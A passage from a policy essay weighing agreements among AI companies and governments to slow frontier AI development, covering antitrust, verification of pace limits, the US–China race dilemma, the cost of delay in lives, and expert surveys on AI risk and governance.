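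The obvious remedy is for people who don't compete with AI companies to set the thresholds and run the tests. Lawmakers can also keep some power to intervene. Felstead cites a draft bill that would exempt exchanges of information about AI risks but still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Exempting models well behind the frontier from the rules would also remove most of the burden on smaller companies. A $5 million test would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million.

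A cap on capabilities would in one way protect the leaders less than compulsory testing does, because it would restrict them first while a smaller rival below the cap could keep catching up. But the leaders could also spend less on research and charge the same prices, which is the usual harm of a cartel. Independent testers would not prevent this, so a government that imposed a cap would have to monitor prices as well as models.

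### Cheating, and rivals abroad

Withdrawing from shared testing gives a company some privacy but no great lead, whereas secretly ignoring a limit on the pace of development could win it the market. Companies will therefore want proof that their competitors are complying with such a limit.

In his proposal, Amodei mentions three things that companies could limit: the computing power used in training, the kinds of training they do, and the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight describe each as a separate legal problem. Computing power is the easiest to check, because the largest training runs need enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. But as software becomes more efficient, companies can do more with the same computing power, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace of AI progress steady. The use of AI to improve AI is much harder to see, since a company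 can do it on the same chips it uses to serve customers.

Evaluators working inside each company could look for this. Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. Banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it, but a Chinese developer has no such obligation to admit American inspectors. Amodei considers coordination with non-democratic governments the hardest part of his plan.

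An agreement among American companies alone could last for a while. Suppose they are six months ahead of the best Chinese developer and cut their pace in half while it continues at full speed. In the next year they make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese developer makes twelve, so their lead is gone and the agreement has delayed them by six months. They must then choose between falling behind and speeding up again. They might keep their lead longer if the Chinese developer depends partly on copying American models, because it would then have less to copy. The delay is useful if the companies use the time to negotiate with China, but otherwise it only postpones the problem.

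Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that an agreement would be as hard to reach as people assume. In April, she pointed out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race were Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI is extremely dangerous. She asked whether, if they decided together to pause, they could bring in the other people they needed and work out how to enforce the pause. China's leader would have to take part, but she wondered what the obstacle was. He might refuse to talk or not care about the danger to his own country, or the four might have nothing he wants, but she thinks people assume such things without checking.

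Five months later, all four endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another, which supports her view that agreeing in principle is easy. By late November they still had no common limit. The difficulty seems to be in the details she expected them to work out, such as what to limit and how to check it. But ten weeks is a short time to negotiate a limit, so the delay is only weak evidence against her. Her questions are also useful to sceptics, who often call coordination impossible without identifying the step that would fail.

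### The case for racing

Some people reject a slower pace and want their own country to build AGI first. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning for racing and then argue against it.

The case against slowing down begins with the claim that AGI could be built soon. Whoever controls it while rivals don't would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough economic and military superiority to dominate the world. An authoritarian government with that advantage could abolish free elections and make its power permanent. If such a government is already trying to build AGI, or soon will be, a democracy that slows down would change only who builds it first.

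Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so delay has a price. They also argue that slowing AI would slow safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and to assist them. Finally, once AI speeds up its own development, a country with a small lead might turn it into a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the situation with these payoffs for the country making the choice:

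| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 2 each instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing endangers the winner too. Making AGI obey its developers would deal with only one of the dangers. Someone could still use an obedient AGI to seize power, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they lost control. A country about to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. They also worry about nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI could locate an enemy's submarines and missiles, a surprise attack would become more tempting, and every nuclear power would have to react faster to ambiguous warnings.

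They then argue that safety research is a reason to cooperate. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of ability before more dangerous ones replace them. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if a developer won't stop when a model fails.

For these reasons, they lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. The game stays the same, because racing against a racing rival still gives 1 and holding back still gives 0. They concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, and their case depends on a country being able to influence its rival's choice. They add that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If the payoff for a mutual race were below zero, the game would become chicken, in which each country does best by yielding to a rival that won't stop. Each would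 then have a reason to appear unwilling to stop, which could itself be dangerous.

Their doubts about how much a country would gain by winning the race are more persuasive. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate others, and such a lead would be hard to keep. They rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced governments. A rival could therefore steal a model instead of building it first, or sabotage a data center. If nobody can get far ahead, a country loses less by slowing down and falling slightly behind. A rapid intelligence explosion would weaken this argument, because a lead of a few months might then be enough to dominate.

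The case for racing is mainly an argument against slowing down unilaterally, even if all its assumptions are true. In its payoff table, mutual restraint ranks above a mutual race, so a country that accepts those payoffs should want an agreement it could verify. The case also gives companies in the same country no reason to avoid testing one another's models.

### What a year of delay would cost

If AI would save lives, people will die because it came later. In June and July 2026, LEAP asked about the benefits of AI under the same scenarios. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 instead of 85. Advanced economies,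 which have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, would be growing by 5% a year in 2050. (The experts expected hardly any change in how satisfied people are with their lives.)

These gaps aren't purely causal either, but they give a rough idea of how much safer an agreement would have to make the world to justify a delay. If it delayed all the extra benefits of rapid progress by one year, about 1.15 million more people would die from the three diseases by 2050. Each year of delay would also shorten the average American's life by seven weeks, which is the extra ten years of life expectancy spread over about 75 years. If the same were true for all 8 billion people, the total loss would be about 1.1 billion years of life. The table assumes that each victim of a catastrophe would otherwise have lived another 40 years.

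| Cost of a one-year delay | Fall in risk needed if a catastrophe kills 10% of people | Fall needed if it kills half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 million deaths from three diseases | 0.14 points | 0.03 points |
| 1.1 billion years of life | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |

A delay seems to do little harm if only the three diseases are counted, but much more if the measure is life expectancy. By that measure, if a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a one-year delay would have to remove a third of the 10% risk to be worthwhile. A tenth is the minimum under LEAP's definition, and the real toll could be far higher. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. But the objection is serious, and people who favor a pause of several years should say how much they expect each year to reduce the risk.

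The chance of rapid progress does not affect this comparison, because an agreement gives up these benefits and averts the extra danger only if progress would otherwise have been rapid. Someone who thinks rapid progress unlikely has less reason to care about a limit on pace, but that is not a reason to think it would do more harm than good. The cost of setting up inspections is different, because governments and companies would have to pay it whether or not progress would have been rapid.

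The objection about delay largely does not apply to shared testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that were already on sale, so the tests delayed nothing. Even three months of testing before a release would do at most a quarter as much harm as a year's delay.

### Tests that go out of date

One of the Chamber's experts warned that Congress could write rules that new technology soon makes obsolete. AI has already outgrown several measures of danger and ability, including Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge and METR's software tasks. A law based on either would now be difficult to apply.

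A bad test can hold back a harmless model, but it may do more damage by approving a dangerous one, because customers and governments will trust the result. Using the same test everywhere makes this worse. Suppose each test misses a certain fault 20% of the time. Three companies using separate tests with independent errors would all miss the fault only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if they used the same test and it failed in the same way each time. Real tests have overlapping weaknesses, so variety helps less than this, but it is still a reason for companies to share results and methods before they agree on a single standard.

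Lawmakers could also give rules an expiry date, or require an outside evaluator's approval instead of a specific score. The Chamber's expert preferred guidance from agencies because they can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. These remedies work fairly well for testing but less well for a limit on pace, because every company must know when the limit applies. If evaluators disagree about whether to stop, each company will prefer the answer that suits it. An agreement on pace therefore needs a common trigger, and is more vulnerable to mistakes in choosing it.

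### Does the market already reward safety?

Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", as Mondaq reports. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, pointed out that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Both are right about many ordinary faults, which can drive customers away or lead to lawsuits.

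As Askell and colleagues argued in 2019, such pressures weaken when the harm falls on people who never bought the product or exceeds what the company can pay. Compulsory insurance could extend liability to somewhat larger accidents, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people. There might also be no working court afterward to hear the claims.

A large study of expert opinion also suggests that present incentives are inadequate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and included experts from 37 countries, according to IDM, an Australian trade publication. Two research groups at MIT organised it,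 and several of the core authors were at the University of Queensland.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush AI into use to gain an advantage and so release unsafe systems. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating, and gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Assuming that they took practical precautions, the experts put the chance between 5% and 10%. The experts therefore thought that such precautions could remove between 40% and 70% of this risk, and that companies and governments would not take them by default.

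The 16.6% can't be compared directly with LEAP's 1% for a catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress, because Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold. They counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Competitive dynamics do harm mostly through other risks on the list, such as dangerous capabilities, so the 24 percentages overlap and can't be added up.

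The experts considered the public and the users of AI most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues see this as a mismatch of incentives, because the people who could act are not the ones who would suffer most. But the study also supports the worry about entrenchment. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from the concentration of power above 10% even with precautions, and 23.5% of them named it among their top three concerns. An agreement that eased the race by leaving a few companies in charge would reduce one danger these experts rated highly but increase another.

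### Whether governments will act in time

Several of the replies above depend on a government competent enough to set limits, inspect companies and protect small competitors. Foreign policy experts doubt that governments will be this capable. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 of them what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that more than 80% expect fragmented governance of AI, and only 5% expect domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with the technology. Respondents also listed regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the officials who are supposed to oversee them, among their main concerns.

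They thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, though Brandt and Segal consider such a deal unlikely. Of the respondents, 54% expect dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expect the ability to stay with a few. An agreement between two governments could cover most frontier development only if the ability stays with a few.

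These experts know more about diplomacy than about AI, and they were predicting what will happen, not recommending it. Their pessimism could help cause the failure they predict, because in a stag hunt, a widespread belief that cooperation will fail is enough to make it fail. LEAP's experts are somewhat more hopeful about individual governments. Their median forecast is a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

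More than 70% of CFR's respondents said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an accident or attack involving AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035, which implies overall chances of about 16% and 31%. Governments that wait for such an event would probably still be waiting in 2035, several years after Kokotajlo's group expects AI to surpass the best human researchers.
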